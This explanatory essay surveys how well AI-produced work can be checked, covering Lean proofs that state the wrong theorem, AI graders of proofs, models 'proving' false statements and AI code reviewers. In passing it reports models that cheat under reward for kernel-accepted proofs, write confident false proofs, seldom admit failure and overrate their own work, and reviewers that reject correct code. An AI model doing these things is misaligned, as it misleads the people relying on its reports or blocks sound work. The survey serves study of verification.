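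People disagree about how much danger remains. In September 2026, a formal-methods researcher and a Lean programmer bet $256 on whether, within a year, someone would publish an AI-generated Lean proof that fools experts. To count, the proof must appear to settle a significant question, pass Comparator, and contain a flaw that takes at least 48 hours to discover, even with two or more experienced Lean programmers spending time on it.

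The researcher and the programmer both expect more soundness bugs. The researcher is betting on the false proof because developers train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and such training tends to produce models that cheat. The programmer trusts the community's tools for examining a suspicious proof in many ways, since a trick that gets past the kernel is unlikely to get past them all, but worries about small flaws hidden in enormous projects. The researcher would also win the bet if the theorem's statement contained a subtle mistake, which no improvement to a kernel could prevent.

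### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The Goldbach conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 20 is the sum of 7 and 13. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) describes a Lean statement deliberately written to look like the conjecture, but the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even number from 6 up. The proof of this statement passed all six kernel checks that Comparator ran.

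The kernels were right to accept the proof, and a seventh would have accepted it too, because the proof was valid. But the theorem didn't mean what a reader would take it to mean. Testing the statement on an example would have revealed the problem, since 3 and 3 don't add up to 20. Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers, and the pair gave the right sum only for 6. The experiment shows that such a flaw can pass every formal check, but it doesn't show how often AI systems introduce one by accident or how often a careful reader would miss it.

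Misstatements also occur in practice. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, collected examples in which AI systems mistranslated ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. They distinguish two tasks that people often confuse:

- In one, someone has already translated the theorem correctly, and the AI must produce any Lean proof of it. Success means that Lean accepts the proof without extra axioms and without "sorry", a keyword that leaves a gap in a proof.
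- In the other, the AI must translate a whole text faithfully, including its definitions and the steps of its arguments.

Success at the first task doesn't show that the written proof is correct, because the AI may have replaced a faulty argument with a different one that works. A Lean proof from OpenAI establishes that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", but Bastounis and colleagues show that it doesn't correspond to the written proof that came with it.

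That mismatch does no harm to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, because the Lean proof settles that if the Lean statement is right. It does affect a mathematician who reads the paper to learn the method or borrows an intermediate result from it, because the kernel never checked the written argument. Such readers have to rely on the methods people use for proofs in ordinary language.

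Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general restriction on translation. They measure a problem's difficulty by how many successive limits a method needs to reach the answer. The halting problem from Wentworth's argument needs one. A method can run the program and answer "runs forever" unless and until the program stops. That answer changes at most once and ends up right, although people may not know when it is final. No finite number of limits is enough to resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing.

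As with the halting problem, a checker can get around this limit by sending back whatever is unclear. Some theorems also need little interpretation. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A reader can compare that claim with its one-line statement in Lean in a minute, however long the proof is. A theorem about fluid flow is harder to compare, because a mistake in the definition of smoothness, force or solution can change its meaning.

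The checker's remaining work therefore depends on the statement and the definitions behind it, which usually grow much more slowly than the proof. Somebody still has to do that work. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% came with some Lean code. By mid-November, three papers without any Lean code had been retracted because of a sign error. The post recommends several tests to run before relying on AI-written Lean code, and warns that in many cases, including OpenAI's release, nobody had yet run them systematically.

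This bears out part of the pessimists' prediction for machine-checked proofs, that errors would move into the statement being proved. It doesn't show that such errors are becoming more common. To find out, researchers would need to count the misstatements in successive models' work, using careful human readings to identify them.

### Programs that do what the theorem says

Proofs about software have the same weakness. The theorem may also cover none of the other software and hardware the program runs on, and none of the input it receives from outside.

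The lean-zip project is a good example. A general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, into Lean and proved the result correct. In de Moura's slides, the theorem reads, in simplified form:

decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*,

for any data smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level. In other words, whatever goes in comes out again unchanged. This is a strong guarantee about data that the program compressed itself. It doesn't specify what happens when someone gives the program a damaged or malicious file that the compressor could never have produced. Nor does this theorem alone require the compressed file to be any smaller, since a compressor that simply copied its input would satisfy it.

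A later search of lean-zip found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One, which no specification ruled out, allowed a denial-of-service attack, in which a hostile input stops a program from doing its job. The other was a heap overflow, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. It was in the Lean runtime, C++ code that the proofs assumed to be correct. The search found no errors in the proven code.

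Sometimes the theorem is about a copy of the program rather than the program people run. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents copied the internals of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean one function at a time. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent, which hadn't written the copy, then had to approve the work. By November 9, it had approved 4,071 functions, and the project covered 16% of CPython.

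The kernel checked all 18,898 theorems and lemmas. Whether they also hold for the real CPython depends on how well the copies match it, and tens of thousands of tests can miss a rare difference. The work still helped find bugs, because writing a proof requires stating what a function does in every odd case. It led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for errors that could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

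Amazon's authorization language Cedar, used to write rules for who may do what in a computer system, has a similar gap between its Lean model and the Rust code that customers use. Its developers narrow the gap with about 100 million random tests a night, and they release a new version only when the model, proofs and tests are up to date. According to de Moura, a test takes 5 microseconds on the model and 7 on the Rust code, so a night's tests take about 20 minutes of computing time.

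Microsoft verifies its cryptographic library SymCrypt more directly. A tool called Aeneas translates the engineers' Rust code into Lean, and the proofs are about the translation. This avoids a handwritten copy that could come to differ from the original, but people have to trust the translator and the Rust compiler instead.

### Scale and cost

Formal proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. The proof for seL4, the central program of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found.

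The two figures measure different things. The seL4 proof covers what the program is supposed to do as a whole, while the new proofs cover particular kinds of failure. For instance, one set shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. Such properties are also easier to specify, because "no memory errors" means much the same for every library, while a full specification has to describe what each library is for. Wentworth's objection about the work of specifying a large program applies mainly to full specifications.

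De Moura's slides describe a project in which Ilya Sergey used Claude to formalize part of Move, a programming language for blockchains, and prove its type system sound. The 39,000-line formalization took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, which makes it four or five times as fast. Claude did the routine parts, but Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies.

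In mathematics, the change has been larger:

| Project | Size | Time and workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | Over 13 million lines of Lean | 11 days, dozens of AI agents under one researcher |
| Classification of finite simple groups (Axiom Math) | About 15,000 pages in the original human proof | 24 days, dozens of AI agents directed by staff |

Axiom Math reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) that its work exposed errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments about finite simple groups. Human experts had relied on those arguments for years. The kernel forced the agents to repair each error before they could finish.

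Checking a proof takes far less time than producing it. Con-leche checks Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, in about 100 seconds. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, so at the same speed the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem would take about nine minutes. The actual checking time could differ a good deal, because some lines take much longer to check than others. The agents needed 11 days to write those 13 million lines.

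Even so, project size is becoming a problem. De Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. At con-leche's speed on Mathlib, checking a billion lines would take only about 11 hours, but the present method of exporting proofs to outside kernels can't handle projects that large. De Moura wants more compact files and checkers that recheck only what has changed. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, plans to make independent checking a routine part of every user's work by February 2027.

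Neither improvement reduces the need to read statements and definitions, and the amount to read grows as AI systems prove more theorems. The Lean FRO's registry, Palomar, publishes the exact statement of each verified result, the libraries it depends on and reviewers' comments, so that one person's reading can serve others. In Tau Ceti, the Lean FRO's AI-written library of more than 3 million lines, mathematicians choose what to prove, AI agents write the proofs and AI reviewers judge each contribution by published criteria. The kernel can guarantee that the proofs are valid, but the AI reviewers have to read each new definition to judge whether it captures what the mathematicians had in mind.

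## Proofs written in ordinary language

More than half of the mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came without Lean code, so anyone who wants to check them has to read them. For such proofs, the checker's remaining advantage depends on how well people and AI models can spot one bad step in a long argument.

A grader has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, that every cited theorem applies, that the cases cover everything and that the conclusion is the statement in question. A single failure can leave the theorem unproved, however good the rest is. The grader's mistakes also add up. If a grader wrongly doubts 1% of sound steps, it will raise a false alarm on about 40% of sound 50-step proofs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Accepting doubtful steps avoids those alarms but lets more flawed proofs through, a tradeoff that doesn't arise when a kernel checks a formal proof.

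In a project called First Proof, mathematicians gave AI systems ten questions from their own research. The strongest public systems of the time failed on nearly all of them, but still produced long, well-formatted proofs. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted the mathematicians' accounts of what went wrong into four kinds of failure:

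- The model invents a paper or a lemma.
- It presents an unproved claim as background knowledge.
- It solves an easier problem than the one in the question.
- It gets each local step right but never checks that the steps fit together.

They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, answer three of the questions. One of its proofs began from a false claim about two probability distributions, with the comment "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory." The rest followed correctly from that claim. All eight proofs in this small sample relied on at least one unjustified claim. A tool searched the proofs for phrases such as "well-known" and had a model judge each one. It caught the problem in only four proofs. The other four mostly applied real theorems or results where they don't hold, without any telltale phrase.

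### Inserted errors and partial credit

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested graders on errors that people had inserted. They started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), each worth 7 points, and introduced errors that should cost a chosen number of points. Logical gaps were the most common kind, followed by misapplied theorems. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions.

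The researchers measured agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, which penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones. A one-point difference counts as 1 and a three-point difference as 9. The formula is

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two graders) / (average squared difference expected by chance),

where "by chance" means pairing the same two sets of grades at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. If the average squared difference is 1.2 and chance would give 5, kappa is 0.76.

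The two experts had a kappa of 0.76, and 85% of their grades were within one point of each other. None of the 20 models reached that level. The table shows some of the results when each model's grade was the average of 16 attempts:

| Grader | With a reference solution and marking scheme | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
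| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The best result was 0.69 with both aids and 0.53 with neither. The best model reached 0.64 in a single attempt with both aids. Ospanov and colleagues mention 0.70 as a common minimum for automated scoring in education.

With the aids, most models were too generous, and GPT-4o gave about three points too many on average. Without them, several models became too strict. GPT-5 mini did better without the aids, perhaps because smaller models tend to award points for anything that resembles an item in the marking scheme.

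Gemini 3 Pro also did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better grader. But the study used only 48 solutions, so small differences between models mean little, and it did not include the leading models of autumn 2026.

Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each grade from 0 to 7 and then judge how fair those arguments were, with more attempts spent on the grades that looked most promising or uncertain. This procedure helped some models, raising Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 with a majority vote to 0.63. However, it needs a reference solution, which nobody has for a new theorem.

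### Natural errors and a simple verdict

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from AI graders. Thirteen people with experience of olympiad mathematics marked 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 matched the human judge's verdict 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% with a majority vote over five attempts.

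When two people marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, so GPT-5 agreed with a human judge about as often as another human judge would. If people's mistakes are independent, this agreement implies that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. If they tend to overlook the same subtle errors, they are wrong more often, and a model that also overlooks those errors raises its agreement score by doing so.

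Because 64% of the test proofs were wrong, a grader that rejected every proof would score 64%, more than GPT-4.1's 61.4%.

Both studies included GPT-5, so differences between models can't fully explain the contrasting results. One likely reason is the form of the verdict. If GPT-5 gives 5 points to a proof that deserves 3, kappa penalizes the difference, but a pass-or-fail test may count both grades as a fail.

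The errors in the two studies also differ. Ospanov and colleagues inserted theirs into otherwise correct solutions, so the surrounding text gives few clues. When a model writes a wrong proof because it is stuck, it may leave several gaps, and a grader has to find only one. Neither study varied the errors and the form of the verdict separately, so we don't know how much each contributed. The inserted errors are the closer comparison for a producer who wants to deceive.

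A reference solution made little difference to pass-or-fail verdicts. GPT-5 scored 89.0% with one and 89.3% without. The aids in the olympiad study may therefore have helped mainly with dividing up the points.

Graders can also help choose between proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, write eight proofs for each problem and pick the best. A random pick would have been correct 26% of the time. When o4-mini marked each proof separately, this rose to 36%, and when it compared proofs in pairs, to 47%.

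*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that the best cheap open models agree with human pass-or-fail verdicts as well as frontier models do, at 1% to 10% of the cost. The best cheap model varied between tests, so a user can't rely on the same one everywhere. Giving the checker the final answer also helps. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model the correct answers to competition problems, and its verdicts on 200 full solutions were 93.5% accurate.

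### Models grading their own proofs

In the Open Proof Corpus, three of the four models tested were least accurate at judging their own proofs. OpenAI's o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs, compared with 85% to 88% of those from the other three models.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a May 2026 paper from the mathematics testing platform MathArena, compares three newer models as graders of their own and one another's proofs. The problems came from the 2026 USAMO, and the table shows the percentage of available points that each set of proofs received:

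| Author of the proofs | After human review | Graded by GPT-5.4 | Graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Graded by Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 74.4 | 85.7 | 80.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 66.1 | 58.9 |

Gemini and Claude both overrated their own proofs by 11 or 12 points. But Gemini overrated Claude's proofs by 19 points, so simple favoritism toward their own work doesn't explain the results. GPT-5.4's grades for the other two models' proofs almost exactly matched the human grades. The test provides little evidence of how well GPT-5.4 grades its own proofs, because they contained so few errors. The human reviewers were checking grades that AI models had already proposed, which may have brought the human and AI grades closer together.

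The best producer available before the 2025 USAMO scored just under 5% on it, while GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 contest. GPT-5.4's accurate grading suggests that the best checkers kept up with producers on olympiad problems, although no study has measured successive generations of graders on equally subtle errors.

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested models on proofs in a very simple formal notation, so that a program could find the mistakes. Models often wrote a faulty step that they rejected when given the same inference on its own. Checking steps separately might therefore catch more errors in proofs written in ordinary language, but it would miss cases where valid steps don't fit together.

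A grader's verdict can also depend on things unrelated to the proof. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), models graded proofs after keeping notes from earlier sessions. Notes about rigor lowered all five models' grades for strong proofs, and notes about empathy raised both Opus models' grades for flawed ones.

### University mathematics

Graders do worse on more advanced material. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) contains 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts marked them. Seven models then graded the same proofs.

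The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest AI grader, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% of all the proofs, which implies that it rejected about 9% of the sound ones. About one in six of the proofs it passed was flawed.

A grader can match the experts' overall pass rate and still be unreliable. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' rate, passing 72.2% of the proofs. But it passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the sound ones, and these errors partly canceled out in the overall rate.

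Some of the flawed proofs looked rigorous but avoided the hard part of the problem. One model had to prove something about arbitrary graphs, which may be infinite, but assumed the graph was finite so that its induction would end. Experts deducted heavily for gaps like this, while AI graders often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. Two of the weaker graders were also slightly more generous to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

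The graders were especially generous in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object. In complex analysis, some graders were harsher than the experts, who accepted routine steps without a full derivation. A stricter rubric barely changed how well GPT-5.2 Pro's grades matched the experts'.

### Proofs of false statements

When asked to prove a false statement, models often write a proof, which must contain an error. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) used an AI model to turn recent competition problems into 504 false but plausible statements, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medalist checked them. One original problem was to prove that a polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that it has none.

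GPT-5, the best of the ten models tested, "proved" 29.0% of the false statements, and DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70.2%. Models that solved more of the original problems generally "proved" fewer false statements, though DeepSeek-V3.1 was an exception. On problems that required a full proof, GPT-5 accepted the false version of 21.5% of those it could solve in their original form and 47.7% of those it couldn't, which are also the problems where it would be least useful as a checker.

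Models rarely report failure on true statements either. Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the Open Proof Corpus included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and o3 produced 109 of those.

*Beyond Benchmarks* includes a harder test with newer models, based on 87 false versions of results from research papers published between February and April 2026. GPT-5.5 claimed to prove about 28% of them, GPT-5.4 about 62%, Gemini 3.1 Pro about 84% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 96%. GPT-5.5's rate is close to GPT-5's on the competition problems, although the research statements are much more advanced. The drop from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 shows that this weakness can shrink quickly. Avoiding false proofs is also a different skill from grading, since GPT-5.4 graded olympiad proofs very accurately and still claimed to prove most of the false research statements.

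Asking a model to refute a proof may work better than asking it to write one. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, had one model develop a piece of economic theory while another tried to refute it, and this exposed three false claims. In this single example, the most polished of three drafts had been checked the least.

### Review by mathematicians

For important results, mathematicians still read the proof themselves. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the maximum number of such pairs to grow only slightly faster than *n*. No single arrangement of points can refute a claim about growth, so reviewers had to follow a general argument. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*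 (May 2026). It isn't clear how long this took.

The experts in the university study spent more than 1,000 hours grading about 1,300 proofs, or roughly 45 minutes per proof, and they worked only on problems in their own fields. The 13 judges of the Open Proof Corpus each graded about 400 proofs over four weeks. They worked faster once an AI model began to list possible problems in each proof, and the researchers found no sign that this biased the judges' verdicts.

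Both projects used problems with known solutions, and a research paper usually takes much longer to check. Assigning nine reviewers to each of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October would require about 6,500 reviews. AI graders could screen the papers first, but at GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates on university problems, screening would remove only about a quarter of the proofs, including some sound ones.

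## Code review and software tests

People can run a program, which they can't do with a proof in ordinary language, and a wrong output shows that the program has a bug however convincing the code looks. Suppose a programmer writes a function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The function passes tests on 2024, 2025 and 2028 but gives the wrong answer for 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

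A test catches this bug only if its author thought of a year like 2100. A reviewer who knows the rule about centuries can spot the bug by reading the code, but one who has forgotten the rule will probably approve it. Someone who runs the function on thousands of years needs another source of correct answers to compare the outputs with. Tests can also be wrong. If the author of a test believes every fourth year is a leap year, a correct function will fail their test for 2100.

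A function can pass any number of tests and still contain a bug. Formal verification can prove that code is correct, but only for the properties its theorem covers, and most software still depends on partial checks. These checks get harder as producers grow more capable, because their code contains fewer and subtler bugs and they write more of it, leaving less time to look for each bug.

### Finding an input that breaks a program

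*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find inputs that expose bugs, like the year 2100. Its benchmark, REFUTE, contains 324 wrong solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The typical solution had passed 17 tests before it failed one. A model read the problem and the wrong solution, then wrote a program to generate an input. The model succeeded if the input obeyed the problem's rules and the wrong solution gave a different output from a correct solution.

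| Model | Problems it could solve (estimate) | Wrong solutions it broke (best method) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 8.6% |
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.9% |

From the first model to the last, the ability to solve problems rose more than sevenfold, while the ability to break wrong solutions only about doubled. On a poster about the work, Sinha and colleagues ask whether verification is easier than generation and answer, "For algorithmic coding problems, we find NO!" Even when o3-mini could see a correct solution, it broke only 9.3% of the wrong ones, so not knowing the right answer doesn't explain the result.

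The comparison exaggerates the difference, however. Sinha and colleagues deliberately chose subtle errors and dropped 58 solutions that random inputs could break, but they didn't apply a similar filter to the problems used for the solving rates. They also estimated those rates from the models' contest ratings instead of measuring them. REFUTE also requires the checker to supply a counterexample rather than only a verdict. A counterexample is easy to confirm but may be hard to find, so the checker has to search for one, much like a producer.

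The researchers also removed 21 programs whose authors had hidden a fault to trick rival contestants. Random inputs would almost never trigger such a fault, but an expert reading the code could easily recognize it. Reading can therefore catch some deliberate flaws that testing misses, at least when their authors hide them this crudely.

Newer models are much better at breaking programs. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) had models attack wrong solutions that had passed one benchmark's tests but failed the stricter official ones. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of them and GPT-5 mini broke 51.4%. With its reasoning switched off, DeepSeek V3.2 broke only 23.8%. *CodeHacker* used a different sample of wrong solutions from REFUTE and gave the models better tools, so the rise since REFUTE isn't all due to the models. But the rise is large enough to rule out REFUTE's scores as a lasting limit.

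Every input that breaks a program can be used to test later programs. After Shi and colleagues added their inputs to the benchmark, its tests rejected about 96% of wrong solutions, up from about 85%, and still passed about 96% of correct ones. The gain might be smaller on programs that the system hadn't attacked.

They then used the new tests to look for false accepts among model-written solutions. The pass rate fell from 83.3% to 81.6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 51.0% to 47.5% for Qwen3-32B without reasoning. So about 2% of the stronger model's solutions that passed the old tests were wrong, compared with about 7% of the weaker model's. In this case, the old tests were more reliable with the stronger producer, because it made fewer mistakes for them to miss.

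### Reviewers that reject sound code

A reviewer who suspects a bug without giving an input that triggers it may be wrong. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program. The models had to judge the programs from the task description and code alone, without running anything.

On one set of 164 tasks, GPT-4o accepted only four of the buggy programs but rejected 26% of the correct ones. When it also had to explain its verdict and propose a fix, it accepted no buggy programs but rejected 73% of the correct ones. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 programs were buggy, the first approach would flag about 98 buggy programs and 236 correct ones, for a precision of 29%. The second would flag all 100 buggy programs and about 659 correct ones, for a precision of 13%.

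In nearly half of the wrong rejections, the stated reason was an error in the program's logic. In another 14%, it was a violation of a requirement that the task didn't contain. Asking a model for a fix may encourage wrong rejections, because it has to identify an error before it can fix one.

Most of the models were already old when the study appeared, but the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also rejected more than half of the correct programs in one set. As a remedy, Jin and Chen propose running the original program and the reviewer's fixed version on the same tests. If the original passes and the fixed version fails, the reviewer's objection was probably mistaken.

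### From CriticGPT to a reviewer in daily use

In 2024, OpenAI used human feedback to train CriticGPT, an early specialist reviewer, to write critiques of code. On errors that language models had made naturally, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated "flawless", but it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

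Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe CriticGPT's successor at OpenAI in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They consider CriticGPT unsuitable for practical use because its developers designed it for simpler tasks. The new reviewer can search all of a project's code and run programs, whereas most earlier systems saw only the changed lines. With this access, GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

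They chose to give up some recall for higher precision, since developers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. In their account, a comment is worth making if its expected value is positive:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. The comment is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If catching the bug saves only ten minutes, the chance has to exceed 75%. A reviewer that follows this rule will not report many of the minor bugs it suspects.

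By October 2025, the system was reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to edits, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written changes.

These figures measure precision better than recall. The 64% of AI-written changes without a comment may be sound, or the reviewer may have missed their bugs. The figures are also only a rough measure of precision, because an author may act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. The seven-point difference could arise because the reviewer is less accurate on AI-written code or because people take less trouble over code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code.

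The study also measured how recall depends on compute, using problems that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. With a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the reviewer still found a large share of the serious problems, which supports the view that checking takes less compute than producing. But recall was consistently higher on human-written code, and it fell faster on AI-written code as the reviewer was given fewer tokens.

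The coding agent and the reviewer use the same underlying model. The agent may have already fixed the bugs that are easy to find, like the reasoning models that gained little from rechecking their own answers. If so, as the agent improves, users would have to spend more on each review to catch the same share of bugs.

The test set includes only bugs that both the earlier reviewer and a person noticed, so it leaves out any that everyone missed. Suppose a project contains 100 bugs, 60 of them in the test set. If the new reviewer finds 54 of those 60 and 4 of the other 40, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall is 58%. If bugs then become subtler, so that only 40 of 100 enter the test set, a reviewer that finds 36 of those and 4 of the other 60 still scores 90%, but its true recall is 40%. A steady score on known bugs could therefore hide the decline that pessimists expect.

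### Known bugs and unknown ones

A project's history reveals some of the bugs its reviewers missed, because developers find and fix them later. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used such histories in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* to build a test of 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. In about half the cases, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the change became part of the program, and in the rest, developers had found it afterward.

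Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, identified 47.7% of these bugs in its first five comments on each change. Claude Opus 5, from July, identified 71.9%, for about $3 per change. Part of the improvement came from Opus 5 writing more comments, about six per change compared with about two for Opus 4.6. Recall from the first comment alone rose from 36% to 42%. The study didn't measure how many of the extra comments were false alarms.

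The bugs come from a fixed set of changes made between 2015 and 2026, so these figures show that checkers are improving quickly but not whether they are keeping pace with producers.

Opus 5 did well compared with human reviewers. It caught 64% of the bugs they missed, but missed 20% of the bugs they caught. Together, they found 82.1% of the bugs. That figure combines two separate reviews, and in practice one review may influence the other. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time.

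Reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that the changed lines alone don't reveal. On another 800 changes from a large company's private repositories, recall fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Agents could have run the code but rarely did, even though running it is the check most likely to expose a persuasive but wrong program.

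This test still leaves out bugs that nobody has fixed. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) approached them by asking AI agents to look for bugs anywhere in a project. It took 20 projects as of January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. Agents that inspected a whole project at once found less than 1% of these bugs. Dividing each project into small groups of files raised recall about tenfold, and the highest recall was 20.8%.

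No more than 8.1% of any model's reports matched a bug that the maintainers had fixed, but most of the rest also described real bugs. A panel of AI judges, told to demonstrate each bug by running the code, confirmed 84% of the unmatched reports on which it could reach a verdict. A person who graded 180 reports without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with it in 93% of the cases where both reached a verdict.

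The agents and the maintainers found different bugs. Agents reported more local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed programs that failed to handle some kind of input. Different models reported similar types of bug, so a second AI reviewer may overlook much of what the first one missed. Paina and colleagues estimate that at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs agents report would remain unfixed after ten years. Some of those bugs probably matter little to users, so a count of valid bugs would overstate a reviewer's usefulness.

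### Security flaws at one company

More capable models aren't always better reviewers. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five models on 150 code samples and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 outperformed the larger Sonnet 4.6 at less than a third of the cost. All five models missed nearly all of the inefficient database queries.

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) found similar irregularities at Airbnb. The study used real security flaws that outside researchers, hired testers and the company's engineers had reported. In one test, the LLM agent saw the change that introduced the flaw. In the other, it searched the code as it stood just before the repair.

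| Reviewer | Found in the change (40 flaws) | Found in the existing code (49 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

With so few flaws, most of the differences between models could be due to chance. The exception is GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 in the first test.

Limited exploration and cautious instructions help explain the reviewers' misses. Opus 4.7 returned an empty report on 12 of the 40 changes without opening a single file, mostly when the change was small. In the test on existing code, all three models explored about twice as much. For changes, the researchers told the models to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm, so some of the low recall was deliberate. For existing code, they supplied a list of files to start from, which made the search much easier than the whole-project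 search in *PROBE*.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri measured only recall, since a report that matches no known flaw may still be correct. When Sonnet 4.6 missed an existing flaw, it made an average of five other reports. All the flaws had reached the company's working code, so a reviewer that caught half of them beforehand would have been a real improvement. Such a reviewer would give much less protection against an attacker who needs only one flaw.

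### More code than people can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The share of changes labeled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%, and each developer came to produce nearly twice as many changes. The number of changes per reviewer also doubled. Automated review came to cover more changes than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

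Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did later bug fixes. This is encouraging evidence that partial checks can cope with more code. But at a constant rate, twice as many changes still means twice as many reversals, and these figures exclude flaws that nobody has noticed. The company also gave its staff unlimited use of AI tools, so it may have handled the transition better than most.

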